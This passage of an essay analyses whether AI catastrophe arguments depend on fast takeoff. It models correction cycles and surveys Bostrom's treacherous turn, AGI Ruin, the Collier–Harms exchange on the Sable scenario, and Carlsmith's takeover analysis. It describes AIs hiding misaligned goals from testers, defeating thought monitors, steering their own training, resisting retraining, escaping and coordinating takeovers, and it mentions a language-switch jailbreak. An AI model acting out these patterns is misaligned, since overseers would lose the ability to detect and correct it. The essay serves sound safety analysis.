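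Yudkowsky's best reply was that an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its abilities improve gradually: "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." Suppose AIs gradually get better at hiding what they are doing. One that can hide 95% of it has good reason to behave well, because people would probably catch it. One that is certain it can hide everything has no such reason, so its behaviour can change completely after only a slight improvement in ability.

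This matters because people learn mainly from what AIs do. In Christiano's argument, a slightly weaker AI fails in the same way but slightly less severely, whereas in Yudkowsky's example it behaves well. Garfinkel's point still applies to even weaker AIs, which are bad enough at hiding things that people catch them.

Yudkowsky also thought warnings would not help much. He expected most developers to be pleased when an early AI avoided doing things they considered bad. At best they would recognise the danger, stop and try to align the AI, but he thought they would fail, and that somebody else would go ahead if they held back. He concluded that even if AI doubled output over four years, "EVERYONE STILL DIES". Christiano said he cared a lot about the last six months before the end, and expected the situation to be clearer by then. Yudkowsky was less confident that people would be able to notice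 it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's programming model, either stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Christiano expected its commercial value to quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually, which would have made it worth at most $160 million a year by 2025. In November 2025 a single AI programming tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, reached annualized revenue of $1 billion, six months after its general release. AI programming tools improved step by step, as Christiano had expected, but they became valuable much faster than he had guessed.

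Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was moderating the conversation with Ngo and described the disagreement without mentioning speed. He asked whether people should expect "a longish regime of pre-scary cognition" that they could study, and whether what they learned from it would let them align the scary kind when it arrived. The first question is about how much time people have to learn, and the second is about transfer, meaning how well a fix that works on weaker systems still works on systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

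### Counting correction cycles

A simple model shows how these two parts fit together. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Let W be the time between the first failure that people can recognise as a warning and the point of no return. Let D be the length of a correction cycle, from noticing a failure to checking the fix. The number of cycles they can complete is

N = W/D, rounded down

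If D is six weeks, a takeoff that leaves one week allows no full cycles (N = 0). One that leaves two years allows 17, and one that leaves three years allows 26.

The critical try is the use of an AI at a point where its misalignment would be irreversible. Suppose that without any earlier lessons the chance of failing it is 0.9. Part of this risk, f, comes from problems that no lesson from a weaker system removes. The rest is 0.9 − f, and each completed cycle removes a tenth of what is left of it. The chance of failing the critical try is then

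f + (0.9 − f) · 0.9^N

| Time available (W) | Cycles (N) | f = 0 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 years | 17 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 3 years | 26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 10 years | 86 | below 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In the one-week takeoff, the value of f makes no difference because nobody completes a single cycle. Yudkowsky could therefore leave open in 2008 whether lessons carry over, as long as he assumed a very fast takeoff. Over two or three years, f becomes the main question. If every problem shows up in weaker systems and the fixes carry over, more time makes the critical try fairly safe. But if f is 0.3, the critical try still has a 30% chance of failing after ten years of practice.

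For a given D, speed determines N, but the value of f requires a separate claim about transfer. Evidence that AI progress is gradual therefore supports a larger N but does not by itself show that f is small. With two years available and f at 0.3, an extra year lowers the chance of failure from 0.40 to 0.34. Keeping the two years but reducing f to 0.2 would lower it to 0.32.

A jump in ability mainly affects f. If the first dangerous AI is very different from the last one developers could safely test, many of their fixes may not work on it, even if they had ten years to practise. But f can also be large without a jump, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that behaves well until it is certain nobody will catch it.

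Concentration also matters because several developers may each face a critical try of their own. Suppose there are five, each has a 0.15 chance of failing, and one failure is enough to ruin everything. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 0.56, so a single leading project would be safer. But if Hanson was right that the other AIs could contain a failed one, five projects might be safer than one, and none of the five tries would be critical.

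### How the window and the cycle can change

The window W starts when people recognise a failure, not when the takeoff begins. If AIs hid their faults so well that the first clear warning came eight weeks before the point of no return, developers would complete one cycle, even in a ten-year takeoff. With f = 0.3, the chance of failing the critical try would be 0.84. Deception can therefore make a slow takeoff almost as bad as a fast one.

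People may also ignore a warning, as most hunters ignored the laws protecting the great auk. If developers acted on only one warning in three, each useful correction would take 18 weeks instead of six, and two years would allow five corrections instead of 17. With f = 0, the chance of failure would rise from 0.15 to 0.53. Yudkowsky's doubts about how governments and companies would react are an argument for a small N, and they don't depend on how fast AI improves.

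AI could also make the cycles shorter. If AI researchers halved D to three weeks, two years would contain 34 cycles, and with f = 0 the chance of failure would fall to about 0.03. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* argues that people should measure a takeoff by the useful alignment work done during it rather than by calendar time. On that measure, even a transition lasting a few days could be under control if AI had made people effective enough. For example, if each correction cycle took four hours, a week would contain 42 of them.

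But the same AI researchers would probably speed up the rest of AI development too. If W and D both halve, N stays at 17. If AI doubles the speed of capability growth but corrections take just as long, because they require human judgement, new laws or months of observation, the two-year window shrinks to one year and N falls to 8. The chance of failure would then be about 0.39 with f = 0, and 0.56 with f = 0.3. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI speeds up corrections as much as it speeds up capability growth.

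The model treats every cycle as equally useful. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an attempt by two outsiders to reconstruct OpenAI's strategy, gives reasons why later cycles may be more useful. During the takeoff, researchers can experiment on systems much closer to the dangerous ones, and governments and the public have something concrete to respond to. Developers could also use each generation of AI to help align the next, for example GPT-5 to help align GPT-6. This works best if the steps between generations are small. If it worked at every step, it would reduce f as well as D.

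The same post describes how buying time could backfire. If developers pause while chip factories keep running, unused computing power builds up. When training resumes, they might use all of it at once and produce a jump. People would have gained time before the takeoff but might lose some of the more valuable time during it. The argument depends on whether a pause would also restrict the supply of chips. A commenter raised the more basic problem that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company cannot simply choose a slow takeoff.

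Corrections can also do harm, which the formula does not allow for. If developers penalise an AI whenever they catch it deceiving them, it may become honest, or it may learn to deceive them in ways they do not catch. In the second case, the cycle looks like a success, but the risk has grown and the next warning will be harder to see. Experiments on current systems can help show how often this happens and how large f might be.

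Above all, the model assumes irreversibility, meaning that a point of no return exists and W ends there. Hanson's world of insurers, courts and rival AIs might never reach such a point, in which case people could always try again, however fast AI improved. A slow takeoff could still reach that point if AIs together became too powerful for people to overrule.

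## The claim restated without fast takeoff, 2014 to 2025

Anyone who claims that a slow takeoff can reach a point of no return has to explain what creates that point and why people would still be unprepared when they got there. In 2008 Yudkowsky relied mostly on speed to explain both. Three later works relied on it less: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. All three argue that there will be a critical try and that people are likely to fail it. An argument can show that one of these claims doesn't depend on speed without showing the same for the other.

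### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014) that it looks as if "we will only get one chance". He reasoned that an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

Bostrom explained the point of no return as a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An AI could gain this advantage in a weekend or in thirty years. He noted that people with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world. He expected an AI to have fewer of the doubts, internal disagreements and worries about cost that restrain human organisations.

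Speed still mattered to whether any one project would get that far ahead. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. In past technology races, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. In a fast takeoff, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started. In a slow one, several projects would probably advance together, and perhaps none would ever be able to defeat the rest. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome. The argument works in a slow takeoff only if a group of AIs can jointly hold the advantage.

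Bostrom's account of why people would fail depends much less on speed. In what he called a treacherous turn, an AI with the wrong goals behaves well while it is weak, because it understands that people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to win, it stops pretending. Unlike Yudkowsky's AI trained on smiles, which had no plan to deceive people, Bostrom's AI knows when people are watching, so stricter testing gives it more reason to behave well.

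He illustrated this with a gradual story. Over years and decades, AIs take over more driving, factory work and military flying. Now and then a driverless truck crashes or a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AIs' poor judgement, engineers build smarter AIs, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude from long experience that smarter AIs are safer. Researchers then build a much more general AI and keep it in a closed test environment. It behaves perfectly there, and they let it out. Some people object, but few listen because their earlier warnings did not come true.

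The people in this story complete many correction cycles, and every one works. These successes lead them to trust the AI that later defeats them, so extra time does not help them.

Bostrom's story passes quickly over the intermediate AIs, which understand that they should hide their goals but can't yet do it well. Suppose, for illustration, that such an AI has a 5% chance of giving itself away each month. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through this stage undetected if the stage lasted two months, but only about a 16% chance if it lasted three years. A slower takeoff therefore makes developers more likely to catch one. That would not end the danger, but they would at least know that an AI was trying to hide its goals.

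Bostrom's argument for a single critical try therefore still depended partly on a fast takeoff, since one AI was unlikely to gain a decisive advantage in a slow one. His prediction of failure depended less on speed, because a treacherous turn can happen after decades of progress, though it is easier if AIs become skilled deceivers quickly.

### *AGI Ruin* and the first critical try

By 2022 Yudkowsky was making the claim without relying on a fast takeoff. He had already said in the 2021 conversations that people might lose control first and the foom might come afterwards. *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, lists reasons to expect disaster, and its third item became the usual statement of the no-retries claim. He wrote there that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI of a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned AI of that level kills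 everyone and nobody can try again.

Yudkowsky defined the dangerous level by what an AI could do. An AI would qualify if it could design nanotechnology and its operators had authorised it to build some. It would also qualify if it could get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients, or if it could manipulate people so well that any conversation with them was enough. Another of his examples was an AI that builds a smarter AI on computers it has hacked. Self-improvement is thus one of several ways to reach the dangerous level, and he set no limit on how long an AI might take to get there.

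He accepted that people could learn from weaker systems beforehand, but thought they could not learn from a mistake that killed them. If people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything, he thought, they would find out which ideas worked within a hundred years, or about 25 tries. He therefore thought people could solve alignment, but only if they were allowed to fail.

Stated this way, the claim that there is only one critical try is nearly true by definition. If a misaligned AI kills everyone, nobody can try again, whether the AI took a week or fifty years to develop. But the definition does not establish that anyone will ever run such an AI. An AI that could overpower the world of 2022 might not be able to overpower a later world with better defences and other strong AIs.

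Yudkowsky needed further arguments to predict failure, and he gave them in other items. He argued that developers have to train an AI in safe conditions and hope that the results carry over to dangerous ones, and that some problems may first appear when the AI can see a real chance to kill its programmers and take their place. Neither argument depends on a fast takeoff. But he also wrote that fast gains in capability seemed likely, and that they might break, at about the same time, many of the things alignment depended on.

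His example was human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, and for a very long time the desires that evolved led people to have children. Then, in a very short time by evolution's standards, people acquired a lot of technology, including contraception. They kept the same desires but had fewer children.

This "short time" was thousands of years, so the example is about abilities growing faster than the process that is supposed to correct them. Natural selection needs many generations to make a correction, and a human generation takes about 25 years. AI developers can retrain a model in weeks, so they would face the same problem only if an AI's abilities changed greatly between rounds of retraining, which again requires fast progress.

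Paul Christiano replied later the same month that Yudkowsky often failed to separate the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try from the claim that they can't learn anything about it from experiments and failures before then. "I agree with the former but disagree with the latter", Christiano wrote. The philosopher Will MacAskill repeated the point against Yudkowsky three years later. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects MacAskill's passage with other reviewers' remarks on the 2025 book.

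Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from small-scale alignment failures and from ordinary trial and error. He thought the lack of a second critical try made the scientific problem only somewhat harder but made the institutional problem much harder, because nothing would force a company to solve alignment before it built a dangerous AI.

*AGI Ruin* says that people can gather information from weaker systems, so Yudkowsky did not hold the second statement literally. But to predict failure, he had to hold something close to it, namely that people can't learn enough. How much they can learn depends partly on how much time they have. The essay's claim that there is a critical try does not depend on takeoff speed at all. Its prediction of failure is independent of speed only if Yudkowsky's other obstacles would be fatal without the fast gains he expected to come with them.

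### One shot at the real test

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book for general readers. Its thesis, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, another semi outsider* quotes in full, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. In a part on why existing plans would fail, they wrote that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." They compared aligning a superintelligence with launching a space probe, running a nuclear reactor and securing a computer against attackers. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they can't bring it back for repairs once it is in deep space.

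In 2008 the claim rested on speed. In this version, it rests on the contrast between "before", when an AI is too weak to take over and people can observe its failures, and "after", when it is strong enough to take over and they can't. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that this contrast reintroduces the assumption of a fast takeoff. In her view, people would fail their one shot only if present AIs were so different from a superintelligence that people could learn nothing from studying them. If progress is continuous, she wrote, whether slow or relatively fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal".

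Collier also objected that the book hardly defends fast takeoff, giving it only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, yet AI took years to cross this range and followed fairly predictable trends. She added that AI companies had corrected some alarming behaviour. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, declared its love for a journalist and tried to break up his marriage. By the time of her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and overtly hostile behaviour of that kind had become extremely rare. She agreed that the same fixes might not work on much more capable systems.

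Collier reported that Yudkowsky had responded to an earlier version of the review by saying his arguments did not depend on fast takeoff. She disagreed. Without some radical break, she found it very hard to believe either that disaster was certain or that every attempt to prevent it would fail.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the book in a long reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He went through the book's main points and concluded that none of them relied on a foom. The book argues that superintelligence is possible, that its makers would not know how to give it the right goals, and that almost any goals would lead it to seek power. None of these claims is about how quickly superintelligence arrives. Harms added that continuous progress need not be slow. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, extended existing trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion.

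He then compared superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that people have only one chance to deflect it. Their spacecraft and their experience using them help, but they can't try again if they miss, because the consequences would be global, lethal and irreversible. People can learn from a weaker AI's failed attempt to take over, but those lessons come from "failures on related goals that are likely easier", and nobody has yet had any practice with an AI that could succeed.

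This is a good answer to the sentence of Collier's that he was criticising. Gradual progress gives people more practice, but it would give them more than one real attempt only if no AI or group of AIs ever became strong enough to make a failure irreversible. Gradual progress alone does not guarantee that.

But the asteroid example also shows that having only one shot doesn't by itself make failure likely. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that was no threat to Earth, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. A dangerous asteroid might be larger and leave less time to act, but the physics would be the same. With enough practice of this kind, people might have a good chance of succeeding on the one attempt that mattered. An AI, however, might behave differently once it could win a conflict with people, which would make earlier practice less useful.

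Harms himself raised the possibility that the first dangerous AI might also be the first to scheme seriously, since an AI too weak to take over might avoid thinking about it because such thoughts would be no use to it. He found it hard to say whether the first dangerous AI would resemble earlier ones, but said that it would be dangerous, and that there would be only one shot at aligning it, either way. He is right that there would be only one shot, but the chance of failing depends heavily on whether that AI resembles earlier ones.

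Harms also thought Collier had misread Yudkowsky as saying that present alignment work is useless. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that the work is relevant but insufficient, because the problem is so hard that civilisation would fail even after a decade of smooth progress. Christiano's objection also applies to this version. Once people agree that the work helps, they have to estimate how far it falls short, and a decade of work should help more than a year of it.

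### What Collier withdrew

In the comments under Harms's reply, Collier said that "foom" had been the most extreme way of putting her point and was not accurate. She now held that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. She thought Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong to believe they had told a story without one.

She also said she was not predicting a good outcome. She thought people might be fine because progress would be gradual, and that the book had not ruled this out. The book has to meet a very high standard because its title says that everyone dies, and she would have agreed with a book that called the risk unacceptably high. Without a discontinuity, she found MIRI's case "maybe plausible" but couldn't see how it could be certain.

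Harms said he liked that line. He agreed that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, but he did not think it had to. Nobody could know exactly what state alignment research would be in when the first superintelligence appeared. By the end of the exchange, the two agreed that a gradual takeoff could end in disaster, but that the book had not shown that a gradual takeoff had to end that way.

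They still disagreed about what it takes to conquer the world. Harms had defined the danger as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over. Collier replied that such an AI could of course take over, but that a misaligned superintelligence might not be capable of it. She expected a wide range of ability levels at which AIs would be better than human experts but still unable to overpower everyone. Biologists had told her, for instance, that the kind of bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios would need many slow experiments in the real world. How people and other AIs responded while AIs were in that range would affect the outcome.

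This objection applies to the critical try as well as the prediction of failure. If an AI's chance of a successful takeover depends on everyone else's defences, no fixed level of intelligence marks the point of no return, and people might be able to delay it by strengthening those defences. They would have to keep doing so for as long as AI kept improving.

### Whether Sable improves itself

Collier and Harms also disagreed about what happens in the book. In its middle chapters, Sable, an AI developed by the fictional company Galvanic, eventually takes over the world. Collier wrote in her review that fast takeoff plays a major role in the story. Harms answered that Sable undergoes nothing like an intelligence explosion until it already controls the planet, and that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their argument didn't require one.

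The book's online supplement supports Harms. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the scenario "especially slow". They say they could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that Sable might then easily have become superintelligent. The story would have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to the events of chapter 9, but they expected readers to find a faster story less plausible.

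The story's opening is less gradual than that. Galvanic has Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, and, in the book's words, "A new sort of mind begins to think." Sable comes from three technical advances. One lets it think on many chips in parallel, and another lets it reason in long lists of numbers instead of English. During the run, it works out that it can influence its own training to gain skills it wants. Its thoughts also drift into something like a new language, and Galvanic's tools for monitoring them stop working. Collier pointed out that no earlier AI in the story can deliberately change itself during training to become a better reasoner.

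A defender of the book corrected several details in her account. Galvanic's engineers had designed Sable to reason in numbers, so it didn't invent that overnight. The book also mentions AIs in 2024 that had thoughts about avoiding retraining, so Sable's wishes are not entirely new. But the defender granted that Sable's ability to steer its own training successfully is new and, in some sense, discontinuous. AI in Context, a video channel that retold the story in a 40-minute film, similarly explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book gives Sable several abilities that the best existing models lacked but might plausibly gain within a few years.

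So the takeover relies on a small amount of self-improvement and a sudden jump that the monitoring can't follow, but not on an intelligence explosion. Collier correctly saw a discontinuity in the story but mistook it for the old foom. Another reader suggested two ways the story could work without the jump. Galvanic might relax its safeguards for a test and leave them relaxed because Sable behaves well, or a routine update might scramble Sable's reasoning and defeat the monitors without making it more capable.

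Yudkowsky and Soares also outline a gradual version. *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of the supplement, lists three other ways such a story could begin, only one of which has no breakthrough. In that one, AI slowly spreads through the economy and works on its own for longer and longer. It often does things nobody quite intended, people find patches and workarounds, and things mostly go well until "some Tuesday" when the world passes a threshold. From then on, AIs acting together could cut people out if they tried.

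This outline contains no foom, no leading project and no jump, so the book's claim about a critical try seems not to depend on any of them. The book also allows for thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act. But the outline is only a few sentences long. The patches have worked for years before that Tuesday, and a gradualist would most want to know why none of them would prevent the AIs from wanting to take over or from agreeing to try. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain this in the outline. They say the case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book about how hard alignment is. In the story they wrote out in full, a jump helps to defeat the safeguards.

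Collier noticed a similar gap in the book's language. Yudkowsky and Soares describe safety measures as "clever tricks" and an AI's abilities as "deep", which makes it sound obvious that the tricks will fail. She asked how anyone could tell a deep solution from a shallow one. Her critic replied that the book gives examples of shallow ones. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and users found in 2024 that asking in Portuguese could get around the training. This is evidence that fixes can fail in new conditions, but it is weaker evidence that they will all fail in the one case that matters, since developers could discover the Portuguese problem and work on it.

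### Three years near human level

The dependence on speed is easier to see in *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the argument that MIRI published in 2025. According to the essay, many alignment problems don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so people would face them on the first critical try "with little time to iterate and no prior experience". The claim about time depends on the dangerous systems arriving soon after the safe ones.

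The essay also stated that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use untrusted AIs safely, objected that this was false for Go, chess, writing and programming. A defender of the essay conceded that the statement was exaggerated. He estimated that Go programs took about eight years to go from playing at all to far surpassing people, and that chess programs took about forty.

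Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that if AIs of roughly human ability exist for several years before far stronger ones arrive, people will by then have had a clear warning and will be able to use the AIs they still control to help with alignment.

The essay's defender asked whether such a three-year window would change the conclusion. Shlegeris answered that it made the question much more complicated, and that after working through it he thought an AI takeover was about a third as likely. A takeover that would otherwise be certain would then have a one-in-three chance of happening. Shlegeris still put the overall risk of a takeover at about 35%. His main complaint was that the essay left out the step that many thoughtful readers disputed.

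Another contributor on MIRI's side doubted that anyone could predict what the window would look like. He thought most plans for using it were far-fetched, and expected that if one failed, the others probably would too. He was 70% confident that most of the essay's points also held in a slow takeoff.

Yudkowsky joined the discussion to deny that gradual progress removes the problem. A city that raises a dragon, he wrote, has to learn how to control it while it is small and then be right about how to control the adult, which could burn the city down. He said it makes no difference whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, or whether there is one dragon or a hundred. Shlegeris agreed that controlling a weak AI differs from controlling a strong one and that nobody can avoid all risk in moving from one to the other, but he didn't agree that the move would probably fail. He argued that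 a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so Yudkowsky had to say which differences between a weak AI and a strong one would stop the lessons from carrying over.

Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical case in which two dozen things change when AIs become able to take over. Developers see early signs of twelve, foresee another six and miss the last six. They have one solution for each of the eighteen changes they know about, but six of these solutions fail because of the changes they missed, and Yudkowsky concluded that everyone would then be dead.

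*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and a doubter, examines this kind of calculation. If 24 things must all go right, and each has an independent 95% chance, the chance that they all do is only 29%. For a 90% chance overall, each would need about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. The doubter points out that the same method would have seemed to prove that no AI could paint pictures people like, since it would have to get hands, birds, colours and much else right. Image generators learned these things together because they are not independent.

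The chance of survival also depends on how many of the safeguards have to work. Suppose there are five, each with an independent one-in-three chance of failing. The chance of survival is 13% if all five have to work and over 99% if any one is enough. Real safeguards would fall somewhere in between, and an AI that planned around them might defeat several at once.

This arithmetic doesn't show that people would pass the critical try. A reader of the dialogue suggested looking at how a team has dealt with earlier problems. A team that has fixed problems only after they appeared is less likely to prevent the next one, while a team that has usually prevented them can be trusted a little more when the stakes are high. A slow takeoff would give people time to build such a record, good or bad.

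Yudkowsky's argument that there is a critical try therefore no longer depends on speed, provided that some AI or group of AIs eventually becomes strong enough to win. Speed still matters to his argument that people will fail, because more time gives them more chances to find the changes they would otherwise miss. Yudkowsky doubted that two more years would be enough for companies like Anthropic, but he allowed that if they were, the world might be able to gain those years through measures less drastic than a worldwide shutdown.

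## Whether a critical point survives continuous progress

Extra years of preparation help only until an AI or group of AIs could take over if it tried. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who objected that Yudkowsky and Soares tacitly assume a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything before it. If AI improves smoothly, there may be no such threshold, and perhaps no moment when failures become irreversible.

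### Smooth progress and sudden success

A gradual change can have a sudden effect. On 28 January 1986, cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. Rubber stiffens gradually as it cools, but a joint either holds back the hot gas inside or lets it through. One joint let it through, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. A reader of the same post offered this as a case in which safety engineering fails all at once. But engineers had some warning, because they had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, and NASA was able to redesign the joint and resume flights in September 1988.

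An AI's success at a long task can change just as abruptly. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the AI completes each step with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is then p^32. An AI that is 90% reliable on each step finishes about 3% of the time, one that is 95% reliable finishes 19% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable finishes 72% of the time, about twenty times as often as the first.

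The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on simulated company networks, including a small, weakly defended one that takes 32 steps to compromise completely. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to succeed. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

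The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the totals as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, seven months after a model first beat the weak network. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected Zero Energy to hold for a lot longer, so even the test's designers did not foresee when models would pass it.

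Other measures rose less abruptly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a separate set of hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a trend that is fast but fairly regular. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, though newer models have since exceeded that rate. A steady rise in general ability can therefore take models from always failing to always succeeding at a particular target.

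The Zero Energy result has limits. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute could also reset the network and run the test again, so nothing in it was irreversible.

A takeover would require many skills besides hacking. In the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher argued that AIs will probably master the relevant skills at different times, so treating a takeover as a single event leaves out a great deal. If a takeover needs all of these skills, it becomes possible later than any one of them would suggest. But its chance of success could also rise more abruptly, for the same reason that success at a 32-step task changes more abruptly than success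 at one step.

### What makes a try critical

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined what people mean when they say that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He tied the phrase to the first point when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, people are safe because no AI could take over even if it wanted to, but after that their safety depends on what the AIs choose to do.

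Carlsmith pointed out that critical tries are common and usually harmless. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is relying on it not to contain a deadly poison, and would learn nothing useful from being wrong. A small experiment near a supervolcano might in principle set off an eruption that ends humanity. Nobody could learn from that mistake either, but it is extremely unlikely. Every extinction risk has a first critical try in this sense, because people have to avoid extinction every time, including the first. A first critical try is alarming only if there is also some reason to think failure is fairly likely.

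People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try, and Carlsmith's example was the moon landing. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface and returned safely. Apollo 11 landed two months later. NASA had practised nearly every part of the mission under conditions similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thought the main worry about AI was that people could not practise in this way. Like Christiano, he kept this worry separate from the claim that there will be a critical try.

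The critical try may even require no special skill. If AIs trained by ordinary methods don't develop hidden plans to seize power, developers who never learned to prevent such plans would still be safe. They would be taking a frightening gamble, though, because they would not know this beforehand.

Passing the first critical try would not end the danger, because developers would probably go on to build even more powerful AIs, each of which would also have to be safe. If ten such AIs each had an independent 5% chance of being misaligned and taking over, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 40%. People also might not recognise the first critical try when it happened.

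Carlsmith also noted that an AI's ability to take over is a matter of degree. Each new AI might have a somewhat better chance of succeeding than the last, so that no particular system marks the point of no return. This matters because a misaligned AI might attempt a takeover too early and fail. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and holding back at c, where c includes the value of any later opportunity. It will try once its chance of success rises above c. If that chance rises gradually, it will be only just above c when the AI first tries, so the attempt will fail, and people will survive, with a probability of about 1 − c.

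An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might have a c of only 0.1, so people would survive nine times out of ten and have an unmistakable warning. In the same discussion of the book, a defender of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepted that an AI might gamble like this if it expected more powerful AIs to come later. An AI that could safely wait might have a c of 0.95, and people would survive only one time in twenty. With a jump in ability, even the AI with the lower c might give no warning, because its chance of success could go straight from below 0.1 to nearly 1. Gradual progress therefore gives people an advantage, but its size depends on how patient misaligned AIs are.

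### One AI or several

Carlsmith distinguished four kinds of decisive advantage, which depend on speed and concentration to different degrees. In the most familiar kind, a single AI could take over without help from any other. It would have to be stronger than everything that might oppose it, including other AIs, and disaster would follow only if it tried to take over. Fast self-improvement or a large enough head start could give it such a lead.

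Carlsmith counted copies of a model as one agent if they work towards the same goals. "One AI" could therefore mean a million copies of a popular model doing ordinary jobs in thousands of companies. A developer with a large share of the market might give its AI this kind of advantage without a large technical lead over its rivals.

He thought people should try to keep any single AI from ever being in this position, which would require keeping power spread among many parties and improving their defences as AI advanced. If they succeeded, there would be no first critical try of this kind, however capable AI became.

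But the safeguards against a single AI may allow several AIs to take over together. People may need AIs to protect computers from AI hackers, to supervise AI assistants whose work they can't follow, and to match other countries' AI-run armies. No single AI could then defeat all the others, but together they might be able to defeat the people who relied on them. Hanson's economy of many competing AIs could reach this point without any project taking the lead, and could take decades to get there as companies and governments handed over one job after another.

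A takeover of this kind requires that the AIs can coordinate and that enough of them choose to. AIs that check one another's work don't automatically have a way to conspire. People could make conspiracy harder by monitoring how AIs communicate, and could depend less on AI agents by using simpler tools whose behaviour they can verify. Carlsmith thought blocking coordination might be an important defence against AIs only somewhat more capable than people, but would be difficult with far more capable ones. He thought it likely that, if AI development continued unabated, some group of AIs would eventually be able to take over by coordinating.

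AIs might also overwhelm people without coordinating. Carlsmith imagined an AI that escapes from its developer, copies itself onto server farms in one country and starts to accumulate power. Later, another AI does the same in a different country, perhaps without knowing about the first. The two might even compete. If this happened often enough, people could lose control.

The danger depends partly on how often AIs escape. If λ AIs escape each week and people need an average of D weeks to contain each one, then an average of λ · D escaped AIs are at large at once. If containment takes six weeks and one AI escapes every six months, the average is about 0.2, and people will usually have contained one AI before the next escapes. If one escapes every week, the average is 6. A fast takeoff could make escapes more frequent without helping people contain them any faster.

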